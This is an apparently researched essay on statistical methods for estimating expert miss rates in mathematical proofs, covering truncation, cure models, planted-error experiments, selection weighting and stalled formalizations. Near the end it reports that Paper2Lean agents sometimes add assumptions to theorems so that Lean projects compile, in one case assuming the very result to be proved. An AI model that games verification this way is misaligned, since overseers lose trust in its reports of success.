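Research on retractions has already run into these difficulties. In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined whether scientists were publishing more flawed articles or journals were retracting them faster. Among 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, the average time from publication to retraction was 49.82 months for articles published in or before 2002 and 23.82 months for later ones. The researchers took this as a sign that journals were acting faster, but cautioned that some recent articles might need retraction without anyone having recognized it yet.

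That caution matters because truncation alone could produce most of the difference. The articles came from a list that closed in May 2012, so those published after 2002 had at most a little over nine years to be retracted. Suppose the number of articles published each month that would later be retracted stayed constant after 2002, and the time to retraction was exponential with the same mean as before, 49.82 months. The list would then show an average of about 26 months for the later articles, close to the observed 23.82. Journals may have become faster at retracting articles, but these two averages are weak evidence of it.

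Truncation is simple to correct for in retraction data because PubMed also lists unretracted articles. A researcher can compare the share of 1998 articles retracted within five years of publication with the same share for 2006 articles. Both cohorts have had the full five years, so truncation can't create the difference.

The same comparison is possible for proofs if the researcher starts from complete lists of accepted papers, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose that within five years of acceptance, formalization exposes flaws in 1 of 1,000 proofs from 2006 and 10 of 1,000 from 2021. The newer proofs could contain more flaws, or formalizers could have checked more of them. To tell which, the researcher also needs to know how many proofs from each year were formalized within five years of acceptance.

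## Why the lag alone does not give the expert miss rate

An analyst who has only a list of lags can't tell whether experts are missing more flaws, even if every date is right and the analyst has corrected for truncation. A short calculation shows why for any pace of formalization, as long as people choose which proofs to formalize without regard to whether they are flawed.

### What the exposure hazard is made of

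Formalization exposes a flaw only if someone formalizes the proof, the proof is flawed, and the formalization reveals the flaw instead of working around it. Consider the proofs that nobody has formalized t years after acceptance, and ignore discoveries by readers for now. The exposure hazard among these proofs is

h(t) = λ(t) · π(t) · Se

Here λ(t) is the checking intensity, π(t) is the share of unchecked proofs that are flawed, and Se is the sensitivity of formalization. If the checking intensity is 0.05 a year, 2% of unchecked proofs are flawed, and sensitivity is perfect, the hazard is 0.001 a year, or one exposure a year for every 1,000 unchecked proofs.

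The hazard doubles if the flawed share doubles to 4%, but also if formalizers work twice as fast, so its value gives only the product of its factors. The lag is even less informative, because it does not depend on the flawed share at all.

To see this, suppose that the time of formalization is independent of the flaw. Flawed and sound proofs then have the same distribution of formalization times. Let G(t) be the probability that someone formalizes a proof within t years of acceptance. The probability that formalization exposes a flaw in the proof within t years is π · Se · G(t). If data collection ends after c years, the share of recorded lags that are no longer than t is

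P(T ≤ t | T ≤ c) = π · Se · G(t) / (π · Se · G(c)) = G(t) / G(c)

The flawed share cancels out, and so does the sensitivity if it stays constant. The remaining ratio depends only on when people formalize proofs. Similarly, if an auditor opens a firm's files in random order, the bad files turn up halfway through the audit on average, whether 2% or 4% of them are bad.

Independence also keeps π(t) constant, since formalizers remove flawed and sound proofs from the unchecked set at the same rate. Independence is the natural starting assumption, but it is often false because people may choose to formalize proofs they already doubt.

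### Two cohorts with the same lag

Suppose two cohorts of 1,000 proofs each have flawed shares of 2% and 4%. The checking intensity is 0.05 a year in both, and formalization exposes every flaw it reaches. After ten years, formalizers have checked 1 − exp(−0.05 × 10) = 39.3% of each cohort, exposing about 8 of the 20 flaws in the first and about 16 of the 40 in the second.

The median recorded lag is the time by which formalizers had done half of that work. Solving 1 − exp(−0.05t) = 0.197 gives 4.4 years for both cohorts. The last two rows of the table show the same calculation with twice the checking intensity.

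| Flawed share | Checking intensity per year | Proofs formalized in ten years | Flaws exposed | Median recorded lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 | 393 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 4% | 0.05 | 393 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 2% | 0.10 | 632 | 13 | 3.8 |
| 4% | 0.10 | 632 | 25 | 3.8 |

Someone who followed the proposal would see no warning in the second cohort, although its flawed share is twice as high. If formalizers then doubled their pace, the median lag would fall to 3.8 years and experts would seem to have improved. If formalizers instead halved their pace, the median lag would rise to 4.7 years and experts would wrongly seem to have got worse.

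Lower sensitivity wouldn't change the median lag either. If formalization revealed only 60% of the flaws it reached, the first two cohorts would have about 5 and 9 exposed flaws instead of 8 and 16, but half of the exposed flaws would still have lags under 4.4 years.

The number of exposed flaws does rise with the flawed share, but it rises with the amount of checking too.

### The mixture cure model

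Medical statisticians have a model for groups in which some people never have the event. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* credits it to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. In a study of relapses after cancer treatment, some patients are cured and the rest will relapse sooner or later. Sound proofs correspond to the cured patients. The model for a cohort of proofs is

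S(t) = 1 − π + π · S_u(t)

where S_u(t) is the survival function of the flawed proofs. As t grows, S_u(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at 1 − π. In principle, an analyst could therefore find π from the dates of exposure alone, by waiting for the survival curve to become flat.

The obvious estimate of the proportion of flawed proofs is the total drop in the Kaplan–Meier curve by the end of follow-up, but it can require decades of follow-up. As *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) explains, Maller and Zhou showed that this estimate approaches the true proportion in large samples only if follow-up can last at least as long as the longest time to an event. In the first cohort above, the curve has dropped by only 0.8% after ten years, though 2% of the proofs are flawed. At the same checking intensity, exposing 95% of the flaws would take 60 years.

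An exponential distribution has no longest time, so strictly no follow-up would ever be long enough. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) proposes a weaker standard of "practically" sufficient follow-up and a test for it. Analysts usually just look for a long plateau at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve. Maller and Zhou also developed a formal test, but according to the tutorial, it can too often indicate that follow-up is sufficient when it isn't.

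A plateau is especially misleading for proofs. In a cancer study, a long period without relapses suggests that the remaining patients are cured, but a long period without exposed flaws could mean that nobody was formalizing proofs. The five dated exposures in the earlier table all came in 2018 or later, so in 2017 the curve for proofs accepted in 1980 would have been almost flat, and an analyst could have concluded that hardly any of those proofs were flawed.

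With short follow-up, very different flawed shares also fit the same exposures. A cohort with a flawed share of 4% and a checking intensity of 0.022 a year has about 7.9 expected exposures after ten years, the same as the first cohort. After five years it has 4.2 and the first cohort has 4.4, a difference too small to detect in a sample of this size. The number of proofs that formalizers have worked through would distinguish the two cohorts, since after ten years it is 393 in the first and only 197 in the second.

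### Counting the proofs that passed

Cure models have to estimate the number of cured patients indirectly because doctors usually can't tell which patients will never relapse. Sound proofs are easier to identify, because a completed formalization that follows the written argument shows that the proof is sound, apart from the errors in testing discussed earlier. We can therefore class each formalized proof as sound or flawed, and the proportion that are flawed estimates π directly.

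In the two cohorts, this gives 8/393 = 2.0% and 16/393 = 4.1%. The estimate does not require a plateau, so it works after one year or ten, although a shorter study will have fewer formalized proofs and so less precision.

The likelihood shows why the dates don't help. Suppose people have formalized n proofs and k of them are flawed. If formalization times are independent of flaws, the part of the likelihood that contains π is

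π^k · (1 − π)^(n − k)

This is largest when π = k/n. The formalization dates appear only in a separate factor, which determines G.

An analyst who codes a proof that passed formalization as right-censored discards the result of the check. This groups the 385 proofs that passed in the first cohort with the 607 that nobody has checked, as though a flaw might still turn up in any of them. The analyst then has to wait decades for a plateau to learn what formalizers already know.

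*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) shows that a direct count can produce a result quickly. The project formalized 50 statements by hand and then had AI models audit them. In seven papers, the audit revealed a missing assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. That is 14%, with a rough 95% interval of 7% to 26% if the papers were a random sample. The audit also found 11 mistakes in the project's own formalizations, which would have badly inflated the figure if nobody had traced them to their source.

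These 50 items are theorem statements, so the count doesn't include flaws in their proofs. By October 2, 2026, AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50. These Lean proofs don't show that the published proofs are sound, because an AI system may have proved the theorem in a different way.

Any direct estimate would greatly improve on what mathematicians have now. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how much trust proofs deserve, notes that little is known beyond anecdotes. One mathematician it mentions estimated that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong.

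### From the flawed share to the miss rate

Knowing π exactly would not give the expert miss rate, because π describes only the proofs that experts accepted. Bayes' theorem relates π to the miss rate.

Let φ be the flawed proportion of submissions, m the miss rate and q the acceptance rate of sound proofs. Of all submissions, a proportion φm are flawed and accepted, and a proportion (1 − φ)q are sound and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted proof is flawed:

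π / (1 − π) = φ / (1 − φ) × m/q

or odds(π) = odds(φ) × m/q. With m = 0.1, q = 0.8 and φ = 20%, the odds are 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031, so π is 3.0%. The other rows change one or two of the inputs.

| Flawed submissions (φ) | Miss rate (m) | Sound proofs accepted (q) | Flawed share (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.9% |
| 11.1% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.0% |
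| 20% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.0% |

In the second row, the flawed share has more than doubled although experts catch the same proportion of flaws as before. This could happen if AI made it easy to write plausible but wrong proofs. In the fourth row, experts miss twice the proportion of flaws they did before, but the flawed share is unchanged because authors have become more careful.

The last row shows a weakness in the miss rate itself. Suppose a journal runs short of space and rejects half of the papers it would have accepted, whether or not they are sound. The miss rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 because some flawed papers are now rejected as uninteresting, but referees are no better at finding flaws. Measuring how well experts read therefore also requires recording whether the referee noticed the flaw.

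Authors can lower φ by formalizing their own work before submitting it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system for doing this, in which AI agents look for gaps and the author decides how to repair them. When the system's developers tried it on their own papers, 5 of the 7 results in one and 15 of the 29 in another needed some revision. If such checks reduced φ from 20% to 5%, the flawed share would fall from 3.0% to 0.7% even if refereeing did not improve.

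A real trend in errors has the same ambiguity. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to count mistakes in published AI papers. The average for the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and the averages for two other venues rose more slowly. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the submissions may have become worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML, a comparable conference, increased from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The proportion of flawed papers is unlikely to stay the same when submissions grow this fast.

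*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal reviewers had overlooked the mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived. The flawed share of this group is 100%, but the reviewers' miss rate also depends on how many flawed drafts they stopped before release. They missed 1.1% of flawed drafts if they stopped 989 others, and 92% if they stopped only one.

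### Planting errors

To measure m, a researcher needs a set of flawed proofs that includes the ones experts rejected. The researcher can create such a set by planting known errors in manuscripts, then send the manuscripts to referees and count how many they accept. The denominator of m is then the number of flawed manuscripts sent out, which the researcher knows exactly.

Several experiments have tested whether human reviewers catch planted flaws, though not in mathematical proofs sent to journals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews the literature and reports that reviewers in controlled trials caught roughly 25% to 33% of the planted flaws, and that training made little difference.

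Reviewers did far worse in an experiment at a leading machine learning conference. Nihar Shah describes the design in his slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). Between 2022 and 2024, he and his colleagues wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers could not have missed them by skipping an appendix. The conference's ordinary review process produced 79 reviews, and Kim and colleagues report that only one identified an inserted flaw.

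Shah warns that the result may not generalize, since all 79 reviews concern versions of one paper. The result also isn't a miss rate in the sense used here, because a reviewer who overlooks the error may still reject the paper for another reason, and an editor may hear from several reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, all three of a paper's reviewers will overlook it 34% of the time. The researcher therefore has to record the final decision as well as the individual reviews.

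Recent experiments have mostly tested AI reviewers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, normally with four errors per copy: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. In the mathematics, these ranged from subtle errors such as a wrong sign on a minor term to blatant ones such as equating quantities with different physical dimensions. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered copies and an unaltered copy of each paper, which was included to measure false alarms.

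The best system caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one caught 81% in machine learning. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points. Most of the systems had a false-positive rate under 10% on unaltered copies. The choice of reviewer can therefore greatly change the measured miss rate, even with identical papers and errors. If the mix of reviewers changed between years, comparing miss rates across those years would be meaningless unless the researcher wanted to measure that change.

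Such a rate also depends on which errors the researcher plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Theoria* (2026) found a similar weakness using 95 machine-generated arguments with planted flaws. An AI judge that assessed each argument as a whole caught 20 of the 32 hidden premises (63%) but 59 of the 63 other flaws (94%).

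An unproved assumption in a mathematics paper resembles a hidden premise, so it may be easier to miss than a wrong formula. If so, a researcher who planted only wrong formulas would underestimate the miss rate m. Litvak says that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that inserted errors can be too unnatural to arise in practice.

Real errors avoid that problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI checkers on mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected. A researcher could send the original versions to human referees who hadn't seen the corrections. However, somebody eventually noticed these errors, so referees might catch them more often than errors that are still hidden.

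The overlap method described earlier for two formalization teams also gives an estimate when two referees read the same papers independently, and it needs no planted errors. The mathematician George Pólya suggested it for proofreaders in 1975, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) justifies it with a mathematical model. Suppose the first referee finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20 flaws, so the first referee catches about 60% of them and the second about 50%.

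Most mathematics papers get only one referee, so a journal would have to commission the extra reports. If referees tend to miss the same flaws, the method also understates their miss rate. This is a serious problem with AI reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a panel of nine AI judges that made the same errors so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

### Formalizing rejected submissions

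The other way to find m is to formalize rejected submissions along with accepted ones. Take a journal that receives 1,000 proofs, with the values from the first row of the Bayes table:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 640 | 660 | 3.0% |
| Rejected | 180 | 160 | 340 | 52.9% |
| All submissions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The journal has accepted 20 of the 200 flawed proofs, so m is 10%. Accepted proofs alone would reveal only the first row.

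The researcher doesn't have to formalize all 1,000 proofs. Random samples of 100 accepted and 100 rejected proofs would contain about 3 and 53 flawed ones, respectively. Scaling these up gives 20 flawed proofs among the 660 accepted and 180 among the 340 rejected, which is again a miss rate of 10%. But this estimate is imprecise, mainly because of the accepted sample. Three flaws in 100 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, which would put the miss rate between about 2% and 24%. A better design would sample more of the accepted proofs and fewer of the rejected ones, whose referee reports may already describe the flaw.

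Journals keep rejected papers confidential, so a study like this needs their cooperation. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide a public alternative in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions and received 39 proofs. At least two expert referees graded each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received one of the top two grades. The organizers published all the proofs and referee reports, including those for the failed proofs.

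Formalizing the proofs that passed could reveal which flaws the referees missed. The reports on the proofs that did not pass describe flaws the referees caught, though someone would have to confirm them. Proofs that passed with minor revisions need care, because a referee who asks for an error to be corrected has not missed it.

With only 39 proofs, the estimated miss rate would be rough. If 20 were flawed and referees had passed 2 of those, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. It would also apply only to proofs by AI systems. The referees noticed that these proofs tended to treat routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, and human authors may make different mistakes. Still, grading a new batch each year by the same rules would give a series of miss rates that didn't depend on how long anyone waited to formalize a proof.

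### Do subtle flaws take longer to find?

The reasoning behind the proposal is still partly right. Referees and later readers have similar training and read the same pages, so if flaws are becoming subtler, the miss rate and the lag could rise together.

Subtle flaws seem to be harder to spot. In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, detection mostly rose with the severity of the error, although the reviewers were AI systems. In a 2012 study by Inglis and Alcock, described in *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018), mathematicians and undergraduates judged short arguments. All the mathematicians and about half of the undergraduates recognized the arguments with clear mistakes as invalid, but the two groups did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable.

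A simple model shows when the rest of the argument works. Suppose flaws are either plain or subtle, and referees miss 5% of the plain ones and 50% of the subtle ones. After acceptance, readers find plain flaws at a constant hazard of 0.10 a year and subtle ones at 0.02, so the average delays are 10 and 50 years. Formalizers check every proof at the same rate, 0.05 a year, and find any flaw in it. At first, 20% of the flaws in submissions are subtle.

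The table gives the long-run averages. The reader lag is the time until a reader finds the flaw if nobody formalizes the proof. The formalization lag is averaged only over flaws that formalization exposes before a reader does.

| Situation | Miss rate | Mean reader lag (years) | Mean formalization lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14% | 38.6 | 13.1 |
| Half of the submitted flaws are subtle | 27.5% | 46.4 | 13.9 |
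| Referees also miss half of the plain flaws | 50% | 18.0 | 9.3 |
| Checking intensity falls to 0.04 | 14% | 38.6 | 15.3 |

The second row shows the case that supporters of the proposal have in mind. The flaws become subtler, the miss rate nearly doubles, and the reader lag grows by almost eight years.

The third row has the opposite result. The mix of submitted flaws is the same as at the start, but referees have become careless and let half of the plain flaws through. The miss rate more than triples, yet the reader lag falls by half because most of the accepted flaws are now easy to find. A growing lag might mean that flaws are getting subtler, but less careful refereeing would shorten the lag.

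Carelessness is a realistic possibility. Shah's experiment involved major errors in the paper's key contributions, yet 78 of 79 reviews did not identify them. According to his slides, GPT-4, a far weaker model than today's, consistently found one of the three errors. That error can't have been very subtle, so lack of time or attention probably explains much of the failure.

The formalization lag responds even less to subtlety. Lean rejects an invalid step however subtle it is, so the flaw is exposed as soon as someone formalizes that step faithfully. In the model, subtlety affects this lag only because readers remove the plain flaws early, which leaves more of the subtle ones for formalizers to find later. When the flaws become subtler, the lag grows by less than a year. Lowering the checking intensity from 0.05 to 0.04 lengthens it by more than two years, with no change in the flaws or the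 referees.

If readers found no flaws, the formalization lag would average 20 years in each of the first three rows. Subtlety could then affect the lag only if it also influenced which proofs people formalized, for example because subtle flaws were more common in long papers that formalizers put off.

The subtlety argument is therefore a better reason to study how long readers take to find flaws than to study how long formalization takes. But the reader lag also depends on readership, because an obvious flaw in a paper nobody reads can stay hidden as long as a subtle one in a famous paper. A study would have to compare papers with similar numbers of readers, and would still need planted errors or rejected submissions to tell whether referees missed a flaw because it was subtler or because they were more careless.

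## Correcting for which proofs get formalized

The share of formalized proofs that turn out to be flawed is a good estimate of the share in the whole literature only if people choose what to formalize without regard to flaws. In practice they choose famous theorems, results that other work depends on, subjects with good Lean libraries, and proofs that somebody doubts. Formalized proofs could therefore be flawed more or less often than the rest of the literature.

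### Why people formalize a proof

The best-documented choice of a proof to formalize is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because Peter Scholze published his reasons for wanting the proof checked. In December 2020 he challenged people to formalize a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen. The theorem is part of a plan to replace topological spaces, a basic notion in geometry and analysis, with objects called condensed sets. *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023) quotes Scholze's ten reasons.

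Scholze wanted his proof formalized partly because he had "small lingering doubts" about it and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world had stopped short of this proof. He also recalled that some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture, but the proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake. People would use the new theorem without looking inside its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed, and he felt that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a foundational result. The project also seemed feasible, since most of the argument uses undergraduate mathematics.

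The formalizers had their own reasons for taking on Scholze's proof. Johan Commelin, who led the project, told Quanta Magazine in *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* that having Scholze's name on it would be "an enormous boost for Lean". He also feared that mathematicians would not care about a long project that confirmed what they already believed, so he asked Scholze to vouch publicly for its importance. An equally doubtful proof by a less famous author would probably have been formalized later.

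About 15 people contributed to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and after six months they had formalized the part of the proof that worried Scholze. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) reports that the project ended on July 14, 2022. Scholze said the proof was correct up to "some usual slight imprecisions", although a subtlety about quotient norms had worried him for a day. In this case, people formalized a proof because it was in doubt, and it was essentially sound.

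In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit. Out of frustration, he started the Flyspeck project to formalize the proof, "in an effort to bypass the referees". According to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the original proof was eventually published without complete certification from the referees. They were unsure because the proof relied on huge computer calculations, not because they had found a serious mistake. The formalization was completed in 2014 and took an estimated 20 years of work.

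Convenience also affects which proofs get formalized. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation. By July 2026 the library contained 20 fully formalized papers, of which Garg had co-written 14. The other six were prominent papers in the field whose results seemed likely to help with formalizing later ones.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* shows the effect of existing libraries most clearly. Its team rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and started with the easiest. They formalized the statements of 36 of the 40 easiest papers and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. They covered 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations. This project concerned statements, but formalizing a proof requires stating its theorem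 first.

If people choose to formalize proofs they doubt, the formalized proofs will probably have more flaws than the rest. If they choose proofs of famous theorems, readers may have already found most of the mistakes. Hales points out that some other projects formalize polished second-generation proofs, whereas Flyspeck began with a newly announced one.

### Weighting by the chance of formalization

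Suppose a field has 10,000 accepted proofs, of which 200 are famous and 9,800 are ordinary. People have formalized half of the famous proofs but only 2% of the ordinary ones.

| | Accepted | Formalized | Flaws found | Weight | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 200 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 196 | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 296 | 14 | | 604 |

The raw share of formalized proofs found to be flawed is 14/296 = 4.7%. This is too low, because famous proofs have fewer flaws and make up a third of the formalized proofs but only 2% of the literature. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by having each formalized proof also represent similar proofs that nobody has formalized. Each famous proof counts twice because it had a 1 in 2 chance of being formalized, and each ordinary proof counts 50 times because its chance was 1 in 50. The weighted share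 is 604/10,000 = 6.0%.

In general, let Yᵢ be 1 if formalized proof i is flawed and 0 if it is sound. Let eᵢ be the probability that people formalize a proof with the same recorded features, and N the number of accepted proofs. The estimate is

π = (1/N) · sum, over all formalized proofs, of Yᵢ / eᵢ

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

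Weighting makes the estimate depend almost entirely on the ordinary proofs. One more flaw among them would raise the estimate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for one more flaw in a famous proof. A rough 95% interval runs from 3% to 9%. To account for subject, age and length as well, an analyst would estimate each eᵢ by regression, which could make some weights very large. For example, if people had formalized only one of 500 papers on partial differential equations, that paper would represent all 500.

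The method assumes that, among proofs with the same recorded features, the formalized ones are flawed as often as the others. People may choose to formalize a proof because it is famous or because they doubt it. An analyst can measure fame by counting citations, but doubt is much harder to measure. Scholze published his doubts, but most people probably mention theirs only to colleagues. Recording signs of doubt, such as an unusually long review or questions on a forum, would help only partly.

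Weighting also requires every proof to have some chance of formalization. The 74 hardest Annals papers had practically none, so no weight can make the other papers represent them. Even if the 14% error rate among the formalized statements held for all 133 papers in the three easier groups, the rate for all 207 could be anywhere from 9% to 45%, depending on the 74. The hardest papers may well differ from the rest. The team found that authors in some areas leave conventions unstated, such as which definition of a solution to a differential equation they use.

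### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Everyone takes the test, but only some patients have the biopsy that shows whether they have the disease, and doctors order biopsies mostly for those who tested positive. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test, and 200 test positive. Doctors biopsy 160 of these and find the disease in 120. They biopsy only 80 of the 800 patients who tested negative, and find the disease in four. Among the biopsied patients, 120 of the 124 with the disease had tested positive, an apparent sensitivity of 97%. But 75% of the biopsied positives and 5% of the biopsied negatives have the disease. Applying these rates to everyone gives 150 cases among the positives and 40 among the negatives, so the sensitivity is 150/190, or 79%. Weighting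 each biopsied patient by the inverse of the chance of a biopsy gives the same answer.

For proofs, formalization takes the place of the biopsy. If the test is the referee's verdict and rejection is the positive result, the correction gives the expert miss rate, as in the earlier calculation with 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers. The correction needs some verified cases in both groups, but people rarely formalize rejected papers, so the existing formalizations aren't enough to calculate the miss rate.

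The Begg–Greenes correction makes the same assumptions as weighting. It allows for doctors basing their decision to order a biopsy on the test result and anything else in the patient's record. If they also order one because a patient looks ill, and nobody writes this down, the corrected figure is wrong. The same error occurs if people choose which proofs to formalize partly because of doubts they didn't record.

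### What remains without the assumptions

Suppose people have formalized 300 of 10,000 proofs and found 12 flawed, and nobody knows how they chose the 300. The flawed share of all 10,000 is then between 0.12% (12/10,000), if the other 9,700 proofs are all sound, and 97.12% (9,712/10,000), if they are all flawed. Bounds like these, which the economist Charles Manski popularized, require no assumptions about selection. The gap between them is 97 percentage points, the share of proofs that nobody has formalized. Finding more flaws among the 300 would raise both bounds without narrowing the gap.

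A sensitivity analysis gives a more useful range by asking how strong the selection would have to be to change the answer. Suppose flawed proofs are k times as likely to be formalized as sound ones. The odds that a formalized proof is flawed are then k times the odds for all proofs, so

odds(π) = odds(flawed share among formalized proofs) / k

The odds among the formalized proofs are 12 to 288. If k is 3, the odds for all proofs are 4 to 288.

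| How likely people are to formalize a flawed proof | k | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely as a sound one | 3 | 1.4% |
| Equally likely | 1 | 4.0% |
| A third as likely | 1/3 | 11.1% |

The extreme bounds on the share of proofs that are flawed require implausibly large differences in how likely flawed and sound proofs are to be formalized. The share could be as low as 0.12% only if flawed proofs were about 35 times as likely to be formalized as sound ones, and as high as 97.12% only if sound ones were about 800 times as likely to be formalized as flawed ones.

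Applying the same range of k after weighting allows for doubts that no recorded feature captures. In the example with famous and ordinary proofs, using k = 3 within each group lowers the weighted share from 6.0% to 2.1%, and k = 1/3 raises it to 16%. Adjusting for fame moved the estimate by only 1.3 points, so unrecorded doubts could easily have a larger effect.

A change in k can also create an apparent trend. Suppose 4% of proofs are flawed in both an older and a newer cohort. If people chose proofs from the older cohort without regard to flaws, but were three times as likely to formalize a flawed proof as a sound one in the newer cohort, the flawed share among formalized proofs would rise from 4% to 11.1%.

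### Stalled projects

A project that stops halfway may have stopped because the proof is wrong, but the stop shows only that nobody has formalized the proof so far. Fortune reported a saying among Lean users that when a proof cannot be formalized, it is always because the proof is wrong. This is nearly right in principle, since a correct proof should break down into steps that Lean accepts. But applying it to Flyspeck in 2010, when the project was unfinished, would have meant rejecting a theorem that the project verified four years later.

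Formalization projects often stall for reasons unrelated to flaws in the proof. Garg's library includes four partly formalized papers. Two need results about computational complexity that Lean's libraries lack, one needs more theory of random processes, and one needs a convergence result for an optimization method. The software used to formalize a proof may also be too weak. *LeanMarathon* reports that Aristotle, a commercial agent, failed on two papers after tens of hours, yet the LeanMarathon agents formalized all seven target theorems from the same papers.

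A stalled formalization is stronger evidence of a flaw when sound proofs rarely stall. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, and formalization stalls for 90% of the flawed proofs and 10% of the sound ones. Then 18 flawed and 98 sound proofs stall, so only 16% of the stalled proofs are flawed. If better tools reduce the stall rate for sound proofs to 1%, that share rises to 65%. A stall is therefore a poor indicator of a flaw now but could become a better one.

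Leaving out stalled projects can bias the estimated share of proofs that are flawed. Suppose people began to formalize 330 proofs, finished 300, found 12 of those flawed, and stalled on the other 30. Counting only the finished projects gives 4%. The true share among all 330 is 3.6% if none of the stalled proofs are flawed and 12.7% if they all are.

A researcher can narrow this range by choosing some of the stalled proofs at random and having experts work on them until they reach a verdict. If two of ten are flawed, the estimate is six flawed proofs among the 30 stalled ones and 18 among all 330, or 5.5%. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a similar procedure in 1946 for people who do not answer a survey. This approach requires a list of stalled projects, but people seldom announce that they have given up.

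Some AI systems can also turn a stall into an apparent success. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on 20 optimization papers, and all 20 Lean projects compiled. After repeated failures, the system may add an assumption to a theorem to make it provable. Expert reviewers judged 21 of 494 items unfaithful to the papers, although the rows of the published table add up to 24 of 497. In one case, the Lean theorem assumed exactly what it was supposed to prove. Seven of the 20 papers had at least one unfaithful item, but a list of compiled projects would show no stalls.

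### Flaws fixed without a report

Authors can also find a flaw and correct it without telling anyone. *PaperFormalizer* produces a revised version of the author's paper with no note or macro showing that the tool was used. Its developers intend it for use before submission or after publication, and sharing the results is optional. A silent correction before submission is harmless because the flaw never reaches an accepted proof. But if the correction is made after publication, the accepted version still contains the flaw and there is no exposure to record.

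Suppose again that the public record shows 300 formalized proofs with 12 flaws, but authors have privately found flaws in another 12 proofs and kept those formalizations to themselves. The true share of formalized proofs with flaws is then 24/312 = 7.7%. This is equivalent to k = 1/2, because only half of the flawed proofs that were formalized entered the record. If the authors instead published repaired formalizations without mentioning the flaws, those 12 proofs would already be among the 300, wrongly counted as sound, and the true share would be 24/300 = 8%.

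Garg found no fatal mistakes in the papers he formalized, but he found unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. He asks whether authors should submit an erratum for each such problem or post a note online, and whether it is reasonable to publish a report on someone else's paper. His library includes a validation report for each paper, which describes any mistakes and any departures from the written proof. If such a report is public and identifies a flaw, its date can mark the end of the lag, so a study of lags should search code repositories as well as journals.

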